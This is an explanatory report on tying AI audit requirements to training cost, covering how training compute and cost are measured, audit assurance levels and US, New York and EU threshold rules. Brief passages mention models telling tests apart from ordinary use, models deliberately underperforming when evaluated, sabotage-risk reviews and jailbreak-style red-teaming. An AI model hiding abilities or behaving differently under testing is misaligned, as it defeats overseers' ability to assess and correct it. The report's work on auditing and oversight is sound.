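# Scaling AI Audits to the Cost of Training: Risk, Ability to Pay and the Measurement of Training Cost

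## What training costs and audits are, and why rules connect them

The training cost of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is what its developer pays for the computation that produces it. An audit is an independent party's examination of a developer's models, safety practices or claims against a stated standard. Under a number of laws and proposals, developers that use more computing power or spend more money on training must accept more testing and outside examination. These rules concern general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text and computer code, interpret images and operate software. Building a leading model of this kind from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey that drew on more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

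### How developers train a large model

A large model is a network of simple computing units, now with many billions of connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. Before training, the weights are close to random, and so is the output. In training, the network is given an example, its output is compared with the right one, and the weights are adjusted slightly to reduce the error. This is repeated an enormous number of times. Abilities such as translating Finnish or finding a bug in a program come from these adjustments and are not written in by engineers, so a model's design is a poor guide to what it will be able to do.

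Pre-training comes first and has traditionally taken most of the computation. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, many of them from the internet, until it has a broad command of language and facts. Post-training then turns this base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on selected examples, reward answers that human raters prefer and, for mathematics and programming, reward answers that a computer can verify as correct. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training, and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, rather than from larger models alone.

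The unit for this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. A model's training compute is the number of these operations used to train it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's speed, in operations per second, would then be the speedometer reading. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten; 10^26 is a one with 26 zeros. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models and data centres, puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. It also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most advanced of their day, has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

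A rough calculation shows why a run of that size needs so many chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, one chip would need 5×10^11 seconds, or close to 16,000 years, to perform 5×10^26 operations, and a hundred thousand chips would need 58 days. Chips in a real run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. If they achieved 40% of their top speed, the run would take nearly five months.

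Developers could use fewer chips and train for longer, but chips and training methods improve so quickly that a run started later on better equipment would overtake a slow one. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile for this reason. Frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020 and would reach that limit around 2027 if the trend continued. OpenAI's original GPT-4, from 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size every month, or one in little more than a day.

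Training cost is useful to regulators because developers must set aside chips, electricity and money for a run, and so have to decide its size before it starts. But people do not yet agree on what to count. Most estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run, which leads to the released model. They leave out earlier experiments and post-training, whereas the European Union's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

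### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. In red-teaming, testers attack the model in whatever way they can think of, for example by searching for a prompt that bypasses its safety rules.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a more elaborate evaluation on 1 December 2026. Its staff had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with serious defences. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether a model could find and exploit a way to compromise the network without human help, when the designers had planned no such route. The institute tested three OpenAI models with their safeguards against hacking disabled, so the results show the models' capabilities rather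 than how the public versions would behave.

The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed in all 12 attempts and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the researchers intended, though no login credentials. The test therefore measured what the models could do from a foothold inside the network, and did not show whether they could have got in from outside. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168 in computing, whereas five months of specialists' time is a substantial expense, so it helps to keep the two costs separate when quoting the price of an evaluation.

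An AI audit involves more than testing a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true (a training compute figure, for instance), from evaluation, which it takes to include any analysis of a model or the organisation behind it. The auditors it describes would do both, with secure access to non-public information. They would examine the models and also how the company makes safety decisions and protects its models from theft, because a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it.

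A review by METR (2026), a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, is an example of this work. In one section of a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR checked this argument using non-public material from the company. It thought that part of the evidence, an internal survey about use of the model, showed little because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. The argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research a great deal before automating it completely.

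METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations. It found that the company was right about the risk but had not made an adequate case for its conclusion, which no benchmark score could have shown.

Whether this counts as a full audit depends on how strictly one defines the term. Brundage and colleagues place an earlier METR review of the same kind, on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible. The "stated standard" is the weakest part of the definition in practice. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet existed for what a rigorous audit involves.

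Developers do much of the testing themselves. They know their models best, but they also want to release them, and Brundage and colleagues say this puts pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early. Private organisations also assess models from outside the developer. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these assessors can access source code, training data, intermediate versions of models and the engineers responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs. Government institutes, chiefly AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release and have found problems that developers then fixed.

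Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private bodies under public supervision because, they argue, governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists. Private auditors may also struggle to find enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Demand for auditors is about to rise. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

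### Deciding in advance whom a rule covers

A government that wants to require audits must decide early who has to undergo them. Developers cannot plan for a duty they discover only after the model is finished, and some precautions, such as protection against theft, must be in place during training.

People can reliably establish what a model can do only after training it, which makes it hard for the law to single out dangerous models in advance, such as those that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists this among several drawbacks of rules based on ability alone. More compute reduces a model's average error fairly smoothly and predictably, but particular abilities improve less regularly. During the development of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, small versions scored close to zero on arithmetic,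 and the scores then jumped at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. They may well be right about the measurement, but the jumps still matter where only a fully correct answer is useful, as with a working cyberattack. In the more recent case of Zero Energy, the people who built the network knew its defences thoroughly and still misjudged what models of the same year could do to it.

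Testing every finished model would not settle the matter either. It is far easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one, and evaluators can reach different results with different methods. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from ordinary use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Thorough testing also takes time and money, so it would be odd to require it of everyone just to decide who should have to do it.

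Training compute does not have the timing problem. A developer can estimate it from the model's planned design and the amount of data, and planned spending is available at about the same time. Outsiders can check the compute afterwards, for instance against the hours of chip time a cloud company billed. Lawmakers have therefore set thresholds, often in FLOP, above which duties begin. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats such a threshold as a filter that selects the models that deserve a closer look, without measuring how dangerous each one is.

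Supporters of this approach give two reasons for demanding more of developers who spend more on training. The first is risk, because models trained with more compute are generally more capable and can therefore do more damage through misuse or malfunction. The second is ability to pay, because a company that can finance an enormous training run can also finance an auditor, while a university laboratory or a small start-up perhaps cannot. Either claim could be true without the other. A small model for biology or chemistry may be cheap to train but still dangerous, and a wealthy company may spend heavily on a model that poses no unusual threat.

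*Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), acknowledged the expense of audits as an argument against making them compulsory, especially for smaller businesses. The U.S. Chamber Technology Engagement Center, a business group, had told the agency that an audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Another respondent, the Certification Working Group, called the costs modest compared with those of development. Both can be right, since they had different companies in mind. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that GPT-4 cost much more than $100 million to develop. A $500,000 audit would be less than half a percent of that, but a quarter of the budget of a start-up with $2 million.

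Audits also have drawbacks besides their fees. An audit that delays a release also delays any good the model would have done in medicine, research or teaching. If only the more careful developers submit to audits, they bear an expense that their rivals avoid. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

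The case for scaling audits to the cost of training depends on two questions. The first is whether models that cost more to train pose greater risk, whether their developers can bear audits more easily, and whether heavier audits would add enough safety to justify the extra demands. The second is whether anyone can measure training cost, or the compute behind it, well enough to base a legal duty on it.

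## What it means to scale an audit to a developer's resources

Scaling an audit to a developer's resources means that the law should never require a less intensive audit of a developer with greater resources, and that at some point on the scale it should require a more intensive one. "Resources" stands for whichever measure of size a rule uses, such as training compute or revenue. In symbols, if R is a developer's resources and I(R) is the audit intensity the law requires, then I(R) never falls as R grows, and it rises at least once. Very different rules satisfy this principle, including a single cut-off and a formula that requires a little more auditing for every extra dollar spent on training.

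### Triggers, tiers and proportional schedules

A trigger is a single threshold that exempts developers below it and places the same requirements on all those above it. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed such a rule. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers whose systems exceeded a set amount of compute would have to submit them to government testing before putting them on the market.

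A tiered system sets several thresholds and increases a developer's duties at each one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would create such a system. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers in the lowest tier would publish a report on each new model, those in the middle would also undergo a yearly audit, and those at the top would also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verifier.

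Under a proportional schedule, audit intensity rises smoothly with resources. The simplest version would set the audit budget at a fixed share of training cost. At 0.1%, the budget would be $100,000 for a $100 million run and $1 million for a $1 billion run. A regulator could also choose a flatter curve, such as adding the same number of auditor days for every tenfold increase in compute. A run of 10^27 FLOP would then get only one increment more than a run of 10^26 FLOP.

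No jurisdiction appears to have adopted a proportional schedule for AI audits, though New York has something similar for fees. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, large developers pay "pro rata shares" of the state's cost of administering the law. These fees do not change how closely anyone examines the developers' models.

Nuclear inspection offers a real example of a schedule. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, which sets out the contents of the agency's safeguards agreements with states, measures nuclear material in effective kilograms, a unit that accounts for uranium enrichment. A facility with five or fewer effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year. For larger plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the maximum inspection time rises with the amount of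 material the plant holds or processes in a year, and is never less than 1.5 person-years. Reactors and sealed stores with more than five effective kilograms each have a limit of one-sixth of a person-year, however much they hold.

Even there, quantity sets only the maximum inspection effort. Inspectors decide the actual effort by looking at the form of the material, how accessible it is and how good the state's own accounts are. A training budget is also much more loosely related to danger than the quantity in the formula, which is the amount of the dangerous substance itself.

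AI has its own schedule for scaling audits, but it is a technical standard and is based on headcount. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) has published ISO/IEC 42006 for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. Its final draft bases the number of days auditors need on how many people work on a company's AI, then adjusts the total for other factors. Headcount is a sensible basis for an audit that mostly reviews procedures, but a company can multiply its training budget by ten without hiring anyone.

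Both schedules scale the time inspectors or auditors spend, which is easy to adjust by small amounts. Other parts of an audit are harder to divide.

### What makes an audit more intensive

Audit intensity has at least five parts: scope, access, frequency, duration and independence. Each can change without the others, and increasing one does not always cost more than increasing another.

The clearest way to scale an audit is to change its scope. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish three things auditors can examine: the model, the systems around it (such as access controls, monitoring and protection against theft), and the company's governance, which includes who may approve a release and how concerns reach the board. They rate model audits as the most expensive of the three and the most likely to delay a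 release. The results of model audits also go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards.

Access ranges from "black-box", where auditors can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, to "white-box", where they can inspect everything, including the weights. Access also covers documents and conversations with staff. More access gives auditors better evidence but makes leaks more likely, so developers have a legitimate reason to resist some of it.

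Brundage and colleagues recommend setting an audit's frequency by how quickly its subject changes. They suggest reviewing governance every year or half-year, reviewing it again after an event such as a major release, and constantly monitoring a model's behavior in use with automated tools. An audit can last from a few weeks to several years. An auditor's independence depends mainly on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on how much the auditor needs the client. In other industries, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees typically counts as a threat to the firm's independence. There are so few frontier developers that AI auditors may struggle to stay under such a limit.

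Brundage and colleagues combine these parts into four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

At level 1, "limited assurance", auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one AI system. They query several versions of the model, run their own tests for dangerous abilities, switch safety filters on and off, read selected documents and interview key staff. They would probably notice that a model readily writes working attack code, but because they take most of the company's statements on trust, they would probably miss an ability that takes skill to draw out or a training run the company did not disclose.

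Level 2, "moderate assurance", takes months at least. Auditors repeat a sample of the company's evaluations to see whether it reported them fairly. They look for signs that the model underperforms on purpose when tested, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers receive. They also compare decision records and staff interviews with the written policies. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, though a company determined to hide something could still do so.

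At level 3, "high assurance", the lead auditor stays for years, has white-box access to every model and may look into anything. Auditors follow training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happen, and search records of chip use for undisclosed runs. Someone other than the company pays them. Level 4, "very high assurance", is for cases where the company may be actively trying to deceive its auditors. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, offer rewards to whistleblowers and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues borrow this level from arms control, and think it could be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

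Cost estimates are very uncertain and range from about $300,000 for a level 1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels. This is a problem for a schedule in which audit spending rises smoothly with training cost. At 0.1% of training cost, a $50 million run would provide $50,000, a sixth of the cost of a level 1 audit, and a sixth of an audit may be worth nothing. A smooth schedule can set how many days auditors work, but tiers suit most parts of an audit better, such as whether auditors can inspect the weights.

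An assurance level is also different from the strictness of the standard. Auditors could thoroughly check whether a company follows a very weak safety policy. A rule that scales only the audit would then give the public high confidence that the largest developers meet a weak standard.

Brundage and colleagues base their levels on how capable a company's AI systems are, not on what it spends. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced companies. That group might include, for example, any company that in the past year had produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They accept, though, that measures of what goes into a model are easier to administer and explain, and let companies predict which duties they will face.

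### Four measures of size

A rule could measure a developer's resources by the compute used in one training run, the cost of that run, the company's yearly development spending, or its revenue. These measures tend to rise together among leading developers, so people often treat them as interchangeable.

Compute is a physical quantity, so a run of 10^26 FLOP is the same size whoever performs it and whenever. Its cost changes with the price and efficiency of chips, and two developers could pay quite different amounts for identical runs. Development spending also includes experiments, failures, data and staff, so a company that trains twenty middling models may spend more than one that trains a single powerful model. A company's revenue may come almost entirely from advertising or cloud storage.

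The choice of measure should depend partly on what the auditors will examine, since compute and training cost describe a model, while yearly spending and revenue describe a company. A company's size is a reasonable guide to how much work a company-wide review will involve, but a poor guide to how dangerous a particular model is. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state replaced its compute-based definition of "large frontier developer" with one based on revenue. Compute still determines whether the law covers a developer at all.

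Rules based on a company's spending or revenue also lack the timing advantage of rules based on compute. They usually use figures from a past period, such as the last calendar year in New York's rule or the previous 36 months in the FRONTIER Act. A new, well-funded company could train a very capable model before it had any revenue to report.

### The argument in four premises

The case for demanding more of developers that spend more on training rests on four claims:

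1. Risk rises with training cost.
2. A developer's ability to bear an audit rises with training cost.
3. Extra auditing buys enough extra safety to justify its cost.
4. Regulators can measure training cost before a model's release.

If all four claims hold, it is reasonable to require more intensive audits of developers whose models cost more to train. For a rule based on another measure of size, the same claims must hold for that measure.

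Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, combined the arguments from risk and ability to pay. He described compute as a proxy for a model's abilities and risks, and said a developer's capacity to undergo scrutiny probably rises with its overall resources. He also said compliance would cost only a small fraction of what development does, but gave no figure. Congressman Scott Franklin made a similar case in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, saying that tying the FRONTIER Act's coverage to substantial research and development investments would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape".

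Belfield wrote in September 2024 that his argument assumed performance would keep improving reliably with more compute and data, as it had for a decade. He thought his proposals would be much less compelling if that stopped, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the need for compute. He also expected only a few companies to carry out frontier runs, once or twice a year each.

Some of this is now out of date. Brundage and colleagues give pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that can go wrong, because later stages of training and use now count for more. Gomez and colleagues also cite an estimate that a major model is released about every 110 days. Many releases build on an earlier training run, so this does not contradict Belfield's forecast, but auditors who had to examine each release would be busier than his description suggests.

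The three forms of the principle require premises of different strength, and a trigger requires the weakest. Models above the threshold must be risky enough, on the whole, to justify one standard audit, and their developers must be able to afford it. How risk changes further above the threshold does not matter. Measurement does not have to be very accurate either. If a run is ten times over the threshold, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two still puts it above the threshold.

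In a tiered system, the premises for scaling audits must hold at each threshold. If a rule moves developers from a level 1 to a level 2 audit when training cost reaches $1 billion, its supporters must show that models above that threshold are enough more dangerous than those in the band below to make the extra months of auditing worth paying for. Each added threshold also gives developers another opportunity to avoid a stricter audit by keeping training cost just below it, and another point at which a poor cost estimate can put them in the wrong tier.

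The main attraction of a proportional schedule is that it has no such lines, but it depends on all four premises holding across the whole range of training costs. Under the 0.1% rule, a model that costs ten times as much gets ten times the auditing. If its risk is only twice as great, the cheaper model probably gets too little auditing or the expensive one too much. Every additional auditor day also has to be worth its cost. An estimate of training cost that is 30% too low always means 30% less auditing, so developers would always have a reason to underreport it.

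The rule itself can also make Premise 3 fail. Brundage and colleagues warn that if a threshold creates demand for more audits than good auditors can carry out, firms may start to churn out poor ones. Heavier duties would then add little safety.

Premises 1 and 2 support different conclusions when taken separately. A company's wealth is a reason to charge it more for an audit, but not to examine its models more closely. Risk is a reason for closer examination, whoever pays.

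### Four difficult cases

For a large company with a large general-purpose model, all four measures give the same sensible answer. The table shows four cases where they are more likely to fail. "Heavy" means at least a level 2 audit, and "light" means level 1 or none. The weather model and the non-profit's general-purpose model both have training runs as large as those of leading developers. The last column is a judgement about the severe risks these rules concern, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

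| Case | Compute of one run | Training cost | Yearly development spending | Revenue | What the risk calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich company, costly weather model | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy | Light |
| Small laboratory, distilled copy of a strong general model | Light | Light | Light | Light | Heavy, if dangerous abilities carry over |
| Rich company, small model | Light | Light | Heavy | Heavy | Usually light |
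| Non-profit with donated compute and no revenue | Heavy | Heavy at market prices, light by cash paid | Light by cash paid | Light | Heavy |

Compute gives the right answer in the last two cases, and training cost does too if regulators value donated chips at market prices. Spending and revenue give the wrong answer in all four. These cases are deliberately awkward, so they are weak evidence of how often each measure would fail in practice, but they do show that some errors would remain even if regulators measured size perfectly.

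The weather model is one of them. It may be enormous, but it forecasts rain and wind and cannot help anyone attack a computer network. Legislators can exclude such models by limiting the rule to a certain kind of model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers only a "foundation model", which is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. New York uses the same definition. It would not cover an ordinary weather model, whatever the model cost.

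Distillation is harder to deal with. A laboratory trains a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one and may reproduce much of its ability without its safeguards. How much this adds to the danger depends on what the original model already lets people do. Under the FRONTIER Act, the compute total includes the original training run and any later changes a developer makes to an existing model. That would cover a laboratory that fine-tuned a sufficiently large model with public weights. But a new model trained only on another model's answers is not obviously a modification of it, so on a plain reading the original model's compute would not count. The law firm Jones Walker noted that New York's original act explicitly covered distilled models. The amended version has no such clause.

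How to treat a rich company's small model depends mostly on what the auditors are examining. A full audit of every minor model would waste their time, while a single review of the whole company could include the small model with little extra work. The exception is a small model for dangerous biology, which no measure of size would single out. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company's wealth would matter only if it had trained at least one model above the compute threshold. The spending and revenue of affiliated companies would then also count, so the company could not escape the higher tiers by moving its AI work into a poor subsidiary.

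For the non-profit, premises 1 and 2 support opposite conclusions. Its model is as dangerous as the same model from a wealthy company, but the non-profit may have no money for an auditor. The FRONTIER Act counts spending as amounts "paid or incurred", which seems to exclude donated compute. Unless the non-profit had rich affiliates, it would have to publish a report on the model but would not need an audit. New York goes further and entirely exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

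The more sensible answer is to examine the non-profit's model thoroughly and have others pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to fund audits without relying on the audited company, including an industry levy and a fund managed by a regulator. With either, the intensity of an audit could depend on the risk, and the charge on the developer's ability to pay.

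## How the cost of a training run is calculated

The fourth premise, that regulators can measure training cost before a model's release, depends on a fairly simple calculation. It uses the number of operations the run needs, the hours of chip time those operations take, and the price of an hour of chip time. A developer can get these figures from its own plans and records, but outsiders usually have to guess at least one of them.

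The European Union has had to explain the first step, counting operations, in some detail because extra duties under its AI Act begin at 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) advised the EU's Joint Research Centre on how to do the count. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) then gave developers official, though non-binding, instructions. Both documents describe two methods, one based on the chips used for training and the other on the model's design.

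### Counting from the chips

The hardware route multiplies the number of chips (N) by the time they ran in seconds (L), their peak speed in operations per second (H) and their utilisation (U):

C = N × L × H × U

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models.

One of the European Commission's examples is an image generator whose developer reported 200,000 hours on A100 chips, the generation before Nvidia's H100. With a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations a second and a utilisation of 50%, the total is 200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 10^23 FLOP. The 50% is a guess, and if the chips ran at 25%, the total would be half as large.

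A chip's peak speed also depends on the number format. Chips are typically about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, so an outsider who assumes the wrong format gets a total that is wrong by about a factor of two. Developers know which format they used, but they too have trouble when a chip trains a model in 16 bits and generates text in 8 bits at the same time, because its utilisation readings do not separate the two jobs. Erben and colleagues suggest using the 8-bit peak speed in such cases. This may overstate the total, but they prefer to be cautious.

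The hardware route does not work for chips that the developer cannot see. For example, a company that trains its model partly on answers bought from another company's model knows how many answers it received but not how many chip-hours they took. The route also produces one total for everything the chips did, so it works badly under a rule that counts only some training techniques. To keep the uncounted work out of the total, a developer would have to run it on separate machines.

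Hardware failures have little effect on the total cost of a training run. During the training of Meta's Llama 3, failures about every three hours reduced utilisation by an estimated 1%. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, which would make a separate log for every chip unwieldy, so Erben and colleagues would let developers report averages instead.

### Counting from the model's design

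The architecture route needs no information about chips. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all of its parameters on every piece of text, the formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, nearly all of which are weights. D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words on which the developer trains the model. The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

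Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compare this with a detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the texts and gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the simple formula is only about 6% too low. A token is counted each time it is used in training. In another of the European Commission's examples, a model is trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion.

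Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parts. For these models, the formula should include only the parameters that are active for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion of them for each token, putting the full trillion into the formula would overstate the training compute twentyfold.

Long texts cause an error in the other direction. The formula leaves out the work of attention, the mechanism language models use to relate each token to others in the text, and this work grows with the length of the text. The omission hardly matters for Llama 3.1, because only about 5% of its training used texts of 131,000 tokens and most of the rest used texts of about 8,000. It would matter for a model trained mainly on very long texts. The European Commission limits the formula to "large" dense models,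 but it counts a model as large if the number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. For a text of 131,000 tokens, that requires well over 11,000 parameters. The smallest model in the annex has 600 million, so the test as written excludes practically no models.

The 6PD formula also omits the compute used to generate training data, which is becoming more important as developers increasingly have models generate text and then train on the best of it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, because there is no backward pass. The European Commission wants developers to count this work, including the samples they discard, if the resulting data is not publicly accessible. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10. If the same model generates the text and then trains on it, each token it keeps takes 20 operations per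 parameter to produce, counting the discarded samples, and 6 to train on. The formula would therefore miss more than three-quarters of the compute in that phase.

Erben and colleagues recommended leaving the generation of reusable data out of the calculation, partly because it is hard to tell from a dataset which model generated it. They also acknowledged that they know little about how developers train models to reason, a stage that used a significant share of the compute at the Chinese company DeepSeek.

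The European Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Developers may leave out safety tests, exploratory research, failed experiments in generating data, and the training of a "parent" model from which they distil a smaller one. They still have to pay for all of these, so a company's official FLOP total can be correct and still be a poor measure of its development spending.

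### When the two counts disagree

The two methods give similar results when the information is complete. Erben and colleagues report that the results usually agree within a factor of two even when outsiders have to guess at missing information. Among 23 models for which both methods could be used, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

This agreement is a weaker check than it seems. The usual measure of utilisation compares the number of tokens processed per second with the most the chips could process given the model's architecture. A developer who puts that figure into the hardware formula has already used the architecture to calculate it, so the result will be close to 6PD. An auditor who wants to test one count against the other needs a separate source for at least one input, such as a cloud company's bill for chip time.

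Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware route for regulation because it is simple, it covers new training methods without a new formula, and cloud companies can help verify it without learning how the model works. The architecture route has an advantage before training starts, because the plan sets the number of parameters and tokens, while utilisation may differ from what engineers expected. For the final figure, Erben and colleagues recommend the harmonic mean of the two counts, an average that falls closer to the smaller number.

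Near a threshold, the choice of average can determine whether a training run exceeds it. Suppose the hardware count is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and the architecture count is 0.7 × 10^25. Their ordinary average, 1.05 × 10^25, is just above the EU's threshold, but their harmonic mean, 0.93 × 10^25, is just below it. Erben and colleagues call the harmonic mean more robust, but it is never higher than the ordinary average, so it favours the developer. This seems inconsistent with their cautious advice on number formats.

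The European Commission did not adopt this recommendation. It lets developers use any method they judge accurate to within 30%, provided they document their assumptions. That accuracy seems achievable for a company with its own logs. Outsiders' estimates are far less accurate, so a regulator who doubts a reported figure would need access to the company's records.

### Turning operations into dollars

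The price of a run depends on chip-hours. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, a study by Epoch AI and Stanford University, multiply the number of chip-hours by a price per chip-hour. Rearranging the hardware formula gives the chip-hours, so the whole calculation is:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

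The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. An H100 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. At a utilisation of 0.35, it completes about 1.25 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 80 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish the run in a little over a month. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $160 million.

Neither the 0.35 nor the $2 is certain. The table shows the cost of the same 10^26 FLOP under different assumptions.

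| Utilisation | $1.50 per chip-hour | $2 per chip-hour | $3 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | $281 million | $374 million | $562 million |
| 0.25 | $169 million | $225 million | $337 million |
| 0.35 | $120 million | $160 million | $241 million |

The highest figure is nearly five times the lowest. A utilisation of 0.15 is pessimistic for ordinary pre-training but more plausible for work that involves a lot of text generation, because a model produces tokens one after another, which leaves the chips idle more of the time. An excellent run, with a utilisation of 0.6 at $1.50 an hour, would cost about $70 million, which is below the table's range.

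If a rule set the audit budget at 0.1% of training cost, the range in the table would put that budget anywhere from $120,000 to $560,000 for the same amount of compute. The cheapest level 1 audit costs about $300,000, so only the higher budget would cover it. A developer knows its own utilisation, so a regulator with access to the company's records would face a narrower range. But an inefficient developer pays more for the same operations, so the rule would require more auditing of its model for a reason unrelated to risk.

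Number formats have a similar effect. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit calculation roughly halves the cost of an operation if utilisation stays the same, but the European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing performance of chips per dollar has also risen by 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices fell accordingly, the $160 million run would cost about $107 million a year later and $72 million the year after that. A fixed dollar threshold would gradually stop covering runs of that size.

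### What a chip-hour costs a company that owns its chips

Many leading developers own their chips or rent them under private agreements, so there is no public hourly price. In a study revised in February 2025, Cottier and colleagues estimated cost in three ways: the cost of owning and powering the hardware, the price of renting it, and the full cost of developing the model, including staff. Their data ended in December 2023, so the dollar figures are now mostly of historical interest, but the methods are still in use.

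The ownership approach starts from the price of a chip. Putting the chip in a server multiplies that price by about 1.64, and the network between servers multiplies it by another 1.23, so an installed chip costs about twice as much as a bare one. Because the developer can use the equipment again, Cottier and colleagues amortise this cost, counting only the value that the equipment loses during the run. They assume that it loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it. After a year it is worth 72% of its original price, and after two years about 52%.

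For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to buy but the final training run cost only $40 million, including electricity. A rough reconstruction gets close to the second figure. The run reportedly used about 25,000 chips, so the purchase price works out to $32,000 per installed chip. If that type of chip had been available for two years, each would have been worth about $16,800 when training began. Over 95 days, the cluster would accumulate 57 million chip-hours, or about 6,500 chip-years. Under the method, each year of use costs 32% of a chip's value at the start of training, which comes to $35 million for the whole run. Electricity would account for most of the rest.

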